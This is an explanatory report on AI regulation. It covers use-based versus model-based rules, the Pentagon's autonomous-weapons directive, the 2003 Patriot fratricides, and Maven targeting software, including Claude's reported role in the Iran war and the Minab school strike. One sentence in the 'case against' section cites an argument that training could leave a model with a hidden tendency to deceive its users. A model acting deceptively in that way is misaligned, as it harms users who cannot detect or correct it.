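# Guardrails for high-stakes AI uses only, and how to separate them from rules on general-purpose models

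## What does it mean to guard only the high-stakes uses of AI?

Guarding only the high-stakes uses of AI means that governments put strict controls on a few uses where one mistake or one malicious user could kill thousands of people, and leave the rest, from homework help to spam filters, to ordinary law or light duties. The usual candidates for strict control are the launch of nuclear weapons, weapons that pick their own targets, and help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

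The *AI Guardrails Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Senate, roughly takes this approach. In its summary of the bill, Senator Slotkin's office urges the Department of Defense to field AI "at speed and at scale". The bill would forbid the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, from using it for mass surveillance inside the United States, and from using lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

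### Rules about uses and rules about models

A use-based rule applies when somebody uses an AI system for a particular purpose. For example, a law might require a bank to check its AI for bias before letting it decide who gets a loan, but not before using the same software to draft a newsletter. A model-based rule applies when the model itself has some property, such as a large amount of training computation or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, even if its owner only uses it to write newsletters. Road law has both kinds of rule, with speed limits for drivers and crash-test standards that apply to a car before anyone has driven it.

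American legislators have drafted both use-based and model-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, take California's SB 1047 as their model-based example. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Developers of those models would have had to plan against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. This kind of cutoff, called a compute threshold, is only a proxy for danger, because no research had shown that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26 operations. An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), instead defined the models it covered as those with capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. Under that definition, somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone knows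 whether the rules apply to it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to banking, insurance, healthcare, education or work. They don't much like either bill and would prefer a trigger based on the company, which could cover, for instance, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

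How narrow a law is depends on the size of its top tier, so a use-based law can be broad. HB 1709, a use-based bill, defined a decision so broadly that an employer who posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post. SB 1047, a model-based bill, would at first have reached only a handful of very large developers.

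A tier is a class of AI uses or models that has its own rules, ranging from no duties to an outright ban. The European Union's AI Act has an upper tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that a model can enter this tier if evaluations show it has high-impact capabilities, or if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Above that compute threshold, the law presumes systemic risk.

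A general-purpose model can do many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. The same chatbot may help a pupil with algebra, a shopkeeper with a tax form and a programmer with a bug, while a spam filter only filters spam. Legal definitions disagree on where the boundary lies. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), some depend on whether the system produces content or predictions, and others on how its developers built it. Researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, point out that people can more easily foresee the harm an algorithm might do when designers build it for one known setting. Regulators have a harder time foreseeing the harm from a general-purpose model because nobody has a full list of the settings in which it will be used.

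### The vocabulary of weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) provides the standard American definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that can fire without a supervisor's approval still counts as autonomous even if the supervisor can step in and stop it. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, seems to qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as reportedly able to find, choose and strike a target with no operator and no radio link.

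A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft, launches, and turns away. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a particular model of tank does not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model it finds would be autonomous.

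A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the choice to a person. A satnav, for example, proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Military versions propose targets or courses of action to an officer.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual list of mass-casualty weapons in AI rules. Anthrax is a familiar biological example. A good CBRN rule allows a chatbot to tell a nurse which antibiotics treat anthrax, but blocks requests for instructions on growing and spreading the spores.

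### Two dangers that need different tools

These terms relate to two separate worries. The first is how a state uses its own AI when it uses force, including whom it targets, what it lets a machine fire at, and who can start a nuclear war. The second is what anyone might do with a model, above all whether it could help a small group build a weapon that kills on a scale that only governments could once manage.

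With the first worry, the user is known. An army has a chain of command, so a rule can fix who must approve a weapon, how its crews train and which decisions stay with a person. The software's sophistication hardly matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. No compute threshold would have caught it. Use-based rules fit this case well, but they have one large weakness, because the state writes them for itself and wants the capability it is restraining.

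With the second worry, the user could be anyone with an account or a downloaded copy of a model. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and a law against using AI to make one would add little, since a person planning mass murder would not comply with it. It is more practical to place controls earlier, with the company that trains and runs the model, which can test it for dangerous knowledge, train it to refuse, and screen its inputs and outputs. So a rule meant to stop one terrible use ends up imposing duties on the company for a general-purpose model, including copies used only for algebra. Rules on models can't replace rules on uses either, because an army could still connect a model that passed every biosecurity test to a missile battery.

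### The case for narrow rules

Supporters of narrow rules start with harms that can't be undone. A bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused, but nobody can recall a warhead or an epidemic. Slotkin's office goes further and argues that militaries should reserve some decisions for people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A ban based on who ought to answer for a nuclear launch, rather than on how often machines make errors, does not weaken as models improve.

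Agreement also seems easier to reach on a short list of high-stakes uses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces the proposed ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons to a bipartisan effort in 2023. In June 2026 the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the draft annual defence bill. The broader bills fared worse. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators stopped actively considering HB 1709 in March 2025. But nuclear launch may be the easiest use to agree on. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to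 opposition from big arms producers, including the United States.

Guarding only high-stakes uses also leaves everyone else freer to build and use AI. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that the law punishes people who commit crimes with computers, but no single law governs how companies build them. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial stake in how AI is regulated. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that liability for the makers of general-purpose tools would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that most of the economic gain from a general-purpose technology comes from many people trying it in many places, and that paperwork in each place discourages them.

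These allies disagree about how short the list should be. Howard would regulate AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, which covers far more than nuclear launch and bioweapons. Others doubt that the models add much new danger at all. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* describes a common view among supporters of openly released models that most harm comes from misuse and from amplifying existing harms.

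The last argument concerns regulators, who are few and often lack technical training. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that broad rules divert them from the risks that most need attention. They use this point to argue for their company-based trigger, but it supports any rule with a small top tier.

### The case against

Critics reply that a single product can have both high-stakes and ordinary uses. The model that summarises an office's email may also, with different software around it, propose courses of action to a commander. Just Security cites Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside officers, and finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories. Some dangers also arise before a model is put to any use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, its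 users will generally be unable to detect the problem, let alone fix it, and the users may be the ones harmed.

Policing uses can also be intrusive. One objection is that a government regulating use must check on everyone's use of everything, whereas a rule on the technology applies only to the laboratories that develop it. Dean Ball quotes this objection in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and calls it a serious misunderstanding. The objection is strong against a law like HB 1709 but much weaker against a ban that binds a defence ministry.

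A second criticism is that harm can build up from uses not classed as high-stakes. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, argues that use-by-use regulation fails to address misuse spread across many uses, and it would sort models into tiers by capability instead. Capability tiers can also miss risks, at least when capability is measured by compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outdid many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of such models working in parallel are safer than one big one. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has some. Each might pass inspection alone, but running them together would create a serious risk.

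Similarly, the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapons, which leaves out most decision-support software. Yet in the war in Iran, according to Just Security, AI was already being used to automate or advise on steps before and after a weapon fires.

Finally, exceptions tend to grow. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's special approvals for autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) pressed the Pentagon to limit such waivers and objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. Changing a weapon's settings can also create an exception, and a less visible one. The Altius, a drone sold by the American arms maker Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but reportedly its operator must still approve each attack. The drone stays in the lower tier only because of that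 practice, which a commander under pressure could want to abandon. Defenders of narrow rules can answer that a waiver at least needs a signature, and since the defence act for fiscal year 2026 Congress must be notified of each one.

### From 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. International talks on such weapons began under a UN convention in 2014 and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017. The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023, and the State Department published a political declaration on military AI that November. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, and SB 1047 was vetoed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the technology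 of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes that order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, rescinded the 2024 memorandum and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. The Senate committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a congressional watchdog's October report on how closely the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines. The Geneva conference took place in November.

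## How does the Pentagon review autonomous weapons?

Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the US Department of Defense, classifies weapons by how much they do without an operator. It doesn't ban any weapon outright, but some autonomous weapons need approval from three of the department's most senior officials before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

Ashton Carter, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in 2012. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it, and went through the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a set of ethical principles for AI, and a working group that prepares cases for the senior officials. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it, but thought it turned a vague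 process into one that officials could follow. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that it "doesn't change the approval requirements", according to another Breaking Defense (2023) article. Human Rights Watch agreed in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the policy had not changed radically, and called it inadequate partly for that reason.

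### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, covers lethal and non-lethal weapons. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon system. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz defended the exclusion of cyber tools, arguing that other policies already govern them.

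For the weapons it does cover, the test is whether a person selects the target. If so, a semi-autonomous weapon may do almost everything else itself. It may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has picked, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact.

The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if it is designed to let the operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Two of the exemptions described below apply only to operator-supervised weapons.

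The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a weapon that needs no further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but the meaning hasn't changed because the same text defines an operator as a person.

### Human judgment, with or without a human in the loop

Every weapon under the directive must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a munition to search one valley for enemy radars for twenty minutes has arguably exercised judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

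Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a nonexistent rule that there must be a human in the loop. A year later, a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

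The vague wording has a reasonable defence. A gun crew with a few seconds to stop a missile can't exercise the same kind of judgment as an officer who has watched a convoy for an hour. Requiring approval for every shot would outlaw the automatic modes of defensive guns that navies have relied on for decades. But a standard loose enough to fit both cases is also hard to fail, and outsiders can't tell whether a given weapon meets it.

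Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. That seems doubtful as a matter of formal policy, because in June the department was still citing the directive as its policy and President Trump ordered an update to it.

### The two approvals

Before formal development, three officials must all approve the weapon: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Before the weapon is fielded, the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

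Formal development starts fairly late. In a major programme it begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product for manufacture, and in smaller ones after a preliminary design review. Laboratories can therefore build and try out early versions before any senior official has looked at them. But a prototype counts as fielded as soon as the military makes it available for real operations, so calling a weapon an experiment does not exempt it from the later approval.

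At the development stage, the officials review the weapon's design and plans. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the commander's limits on time and place, and that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also check the test plans, a preliminary legal review, and the protections against malfunction, tampering and hacking. If the weapon uses AI, they need to see a plan for meeting the department's AI principles, which include being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

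Before the officials approve a weapon for fielding, testers must have tried it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it starts doing something nobody intended. Operators need training in what the weapon can and can't do, and controls that show what it is doing at any moment. The department must have a way to detect when the weapon's surroundings, data or use change enough to cause failures. Lawyers must have completed their review.

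The directive sets no numerical standard for passing, such as a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target. The amount of testing depends on how bad a mistake would be, and "minimizing" failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. A single number would hardly suit both a torpedo and a swarm of small drones, but without one the directive leaves almost everything to the judgment of the three officials.

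A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. This rule is sensible for hardware that changes every few years, but when a drone's makers retrain its software every few weeks, somebody has to decide each time whether the new version is substantially different.

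### Exemptions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only materiel;
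- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending bases and crews. It does not require the attack to be fast or overwhelming, and it lacks the words "local defense". That seems backwards, since losing a drone boat matters less than losing a ship with sailors on board.

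An exempt weapon avoids only the three signatures. It still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows human judgment. The department must write down why the weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. Before commanders use or modify the weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover, they must get the senior approval it skipped.

The military service that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so an interested party first decides whether a review is needed. The working group can advise only when asked. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to clarify who decides that a weapon needs review. The written record of each exemption helps clarify this inside the department, but the directive does not require anyone to publish it.

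The three under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, who normally carry out the senior review, can each ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it for urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the human judgment standard and the ordinary testing rules still apply. But the directive does not define "urgent" or say when a waiver expires.

### Three weapons on the flow chart

Under the flow chart, a weapon does not need senior review if it meets any of four conditions: an earlier approval covers it or it is meant only for semi-autonomous use; it defends bases or crews, under supervision, against the kinds of attack listed above; it defends uncrewed vehicles under supervision; or it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel.

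A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target. One that searches for any tank of a certain model and attacks the first it finds is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group of targets. Suppose it is also new, so no earlier approval covers it. It seeks out targets rather than defending anything, and it explodes, so the answer to all four questions is no and it needs senior review at both stages. An abort button for the operator would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because it isn't defending anything.

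The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends many American warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to approve the shot. It is as autonomous as the loitering munition, but it qualifies for the exemption for defending crews because it protects a crewed ship from an attack that leaves very little time to respond, it shoots at equipment, and the crew can stop it. It therefore follows the normal process for buying weapons. It would lose the exemption if the Navy removed the crew's ability to stop it or set it to target people in the water.

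The last example is a drone whose operator selects a truck on a screen. The enemy then jams the radio link, and the drone carries on and hits the truck. The drone is semi-autonomous, even though no human can intervene once the link is lost, because a person selected the truck and the directive expressly allows a weapon to home in on a selected target by itself. It is therefore exempt from senior review under the first question.

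That changes if the drone loses sight of the truck and its software looks for another one. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) explicitly covered this case by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not attack anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits that requirement. Its definitions lead to the same answer, but an engineer has to work out from the glossary that a drone meant to pick a replacement target has an autonomous mode and therefore needs review.

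### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons assumes that a crew who can stop the weapon will do so when it makes a mistake. That assumption faced a hard test in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people in them. The directive did not exist yet, but a Patriot guarding a base against missiles fits the exemption well.

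On 23 March, the Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, so a person did approve this shot, relying on the computer's classification.

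The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's crew lacked a wider picture of the sky because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it flew on.

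On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, meaning only to prepare for a shot. The battery was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

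In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few Iraqi missiles and tens of thousands of allied flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Senior review might not have prevented this, since three officials in Washington would not have known that one battery was missing its radios. But the review covers several of the things that went wrong, including the risk to non-targets, changes in the surroundings, and whether crews understand the system's limits. Exempt weapons have to meet similar standards, but without a check by three senior officials. Under the directive, supervision is also a property of the weapon's design. The Patriot's design allowed for supervision, and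 the crews could have held their fire, but they had too little time and too little independent information to know that they should.

### How many weapons have gone through review?

There appears to be no public count of the weapons that senior officials have reviewed, approved or granted a waiver. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the 2012 version of the review, a finding Human Rights Watch quoted in 2023. In January 2023 campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any had done so since, and the official would not comment on individual systems. A spokesperson gave a similar answer in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

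This is hard to interpret. The services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need the review, either because it worked as a deterrent or just because it was too much trouble. They may have fitted every weapon into an exemption. Or the Pentagon may have approved some weapons and kept the approvals secret.

The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports, together with the notices of waivers that Congress now receives, should let lawmakers see whether the department routinely uses urgent need as an excuse for waivers. The public will be able to see this only if the department or the committees release the figures.

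### The 2026 rewrite

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. The White House memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for a new version and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been made public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The department may have missed the deadline or may be using a text it has not released. A separate law requires it to tell Congress, but not the public, within 30 days of changing the directive.

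The memorandum only hints at what the new version should contain. It calls for the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could arguably meet that definition if someone corrected it after a bad strike. The 2023 directive calls for human judgment over the use of force itself, but the memorandum does not mention human judgment.

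Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the "compressed" timetable in a letter that DefenseScoop obtained (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, and whether adversaries might use such incidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. These are fair questions after the Patriot cases. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons whatever the new text required. That is probably true of commanders in general, but the Army also wanted a reliable Patriot, and this did not prevent those cases.

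### Update the definitions or overhaul them?

The rewrite has also revived an argument about what the directive should count as an autonomous weapon. Just Security wants to keep the existing definitions but tighten them. Their main advantage is that they are based on who selects the target, not on the kind of software used, so they don't go out of date with each new model. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI would be outdated within six months. If he is right, that is a good reason to keep the definitions from referring to current technology.

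There is plenty to tighten in the policy, including the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Suppose an operator draws a box on a map and tells a drone to attack any tank inside it. If the operator knows that the box contains only one enemy formation, the operator has arguably selected a specific group, and the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator is guessing what is in the box, the drone is selecting the targets and is autonomous. The same weapon with the same settings could therefore fall into either category, depending on how good the operator's intelligence was. An update could specify how much the operator has to know for the weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

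*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a much bigger change. It would treat the "kill chain" software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If such software picked a building and passed the coordinates to an ordinary guided missile, a reviewer who examined only the missile would find nothing autonomous about it, because the missile only flies where it is sent.

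The directive leaves the term "weapon system" to a general military dictionary and excludes autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". Supporters of an update could argue that the existing definition already covers this case if the term means the software and the missile together, but a military service would have some room to argue that its software alone is not a weapon system. Programs that only recommend targets to a person would be even harder to classify.

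The overhaul would be hard to put into practice because the senior review suits weapons that reach a development milestone, go through years of testing and then arrive in the field. Targeting software may change every week and serve dozens of weapons at once. If every substantial change went to the same three officials, they would either delay approvals or start signing without reading. An overhaul would need a different kind of review for software, probably with continuous testing and a lower-ranking official to approve routine changes. Without such a review, a wider definition would mostly produce more requests for waivers.

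## What happens with AI that recommends targets but does not fire?

Software that recommends targets usually needs no senior review at the Pentagon, because a person still makes the final choice. Under Directive 3000.09, an analyst who approves a building that a program suggested has arguably selected it, even if the analyst knew only what the program displayed about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is not itself lethal but has lethal implications.

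The laws of war still apply. They require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that they are not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). That duty is the same whether the suggested target came from a program, a spy or an old map. But it applies to each attack separately, and the directive does not require anyone to show beforehand that the software leaves analysts enough time and information to meet it.

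The program also influences who gets attacked, even though officers make the final choice. They choose from the options on their screens, so they focus on buildings at the top of a ranked list and don't consider those the program leaves out.

### From sensor to strike

Software now does some of the work at almost every step between a sensor and a strike. The table below draws on descriptions of Maven in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Its information on the approval step comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting.

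| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals | Decide where to look |
| Detect | Finds possible targets in the images and draws a box around each | Confirm or correct the label |
| Combine | Puts every source on one map and summarises documents | Judge what the object is and who is near it |
| Nominate | Suggests targets with coordinates and ranks them by importance | Decide what goes on the list |
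| Approve | No publicly described role | Lawyers advise, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, signs off |
| Match a weapon | Ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Give the order |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists | Decide whether to strike again |

Before Maven, analysts spent most of their day on the first three steps. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, recalled that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software has cut the gathering to minutes or seconds. The human checks are now the slowest part of the process, so a commander in a hurry has most reason to shorten them.

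### Maven and its language models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, the map-based program that American commanders now use. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

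The best-known evidence of what AI that recommends targets can do comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison concerns efficiency in an exercise, so it doesn't show how often either team would have picked the wrong target in a war.

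According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the eventual goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds without breaks. Some decisions would be trivial, such as dismissing a tractor that the software had labelled a tank, while others would be about whether to kill someone.

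Maven's early models were specialised for recognising objects in images. General-purpose models arrived after November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Officers can ask a language model questions in plain English, and it can summarise reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. CSIS cites an estimate, covering only speed, from one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has supplied Maven's image-recognition models. The official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

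### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News organisations reported that the military used Claude in the operation through a Palantir system they did not name. Claude's tasks are not publicly known. It may have helped choose targets, or only summarised intelligence.

More is known about Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The New York Times (2026) described a narrower role, in which Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These descriptions could both be accurate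 if Claude identifies places to examine and a person, or another part of Maven, selects targets from among them. Defense One (2026) warned against treating Claude as the system that ran the campaign, since it was one component of Maven.

Maven as a whole did more, suggesting targets, supplying precise coordinates and ranking the targets by importance while officers planned the attack, people familiar with its use told the Washington Post. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These targets can't all be attributed to Maven, because the United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how the software had performed.

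President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology just before the attack, but removing it took months. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A replacement model used in the same way would still be decision support.

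### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Researchers have identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Video appears to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026).

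Out-of-date intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that a wall and separate entrances divided it from the base by early 2016. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed it as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly used that data to set the strike's coordinates. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, citing public reporting, that an analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019 but officials kept revalidating the school as a military target.

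Commanders may also have had a more recent warning. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that target databases contained warnings that some intelligence on Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the rest of what is known.

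The evidence about AI is much thinner. The school was on an American target list and Maven was suggesting and ranking targets for the operation, but nobody has published evidence that Maven or Claude proposed the school. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the site had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but also calls AI's role unclear. However, a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign say the people who built the lists were responsible. Some of these sources may want to protect the software's reputation.

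Both versions could be partly true. People could have put the building in the database years earlier, and Maven could then have ranked it and moved it along faster than anyone could recheck it. Only the targeting records would settle this, and the Pentagon has not released them.

The Pentagon has said little publicly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Hegseth said the department was investigating and that "we never target civilians". Central Command would not discuss whether AI had a role. An officer from outside the command reportedly submitted an investigation report in April. A US official told Cohen that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The inquiry was still open in November, according to Friends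 Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026).

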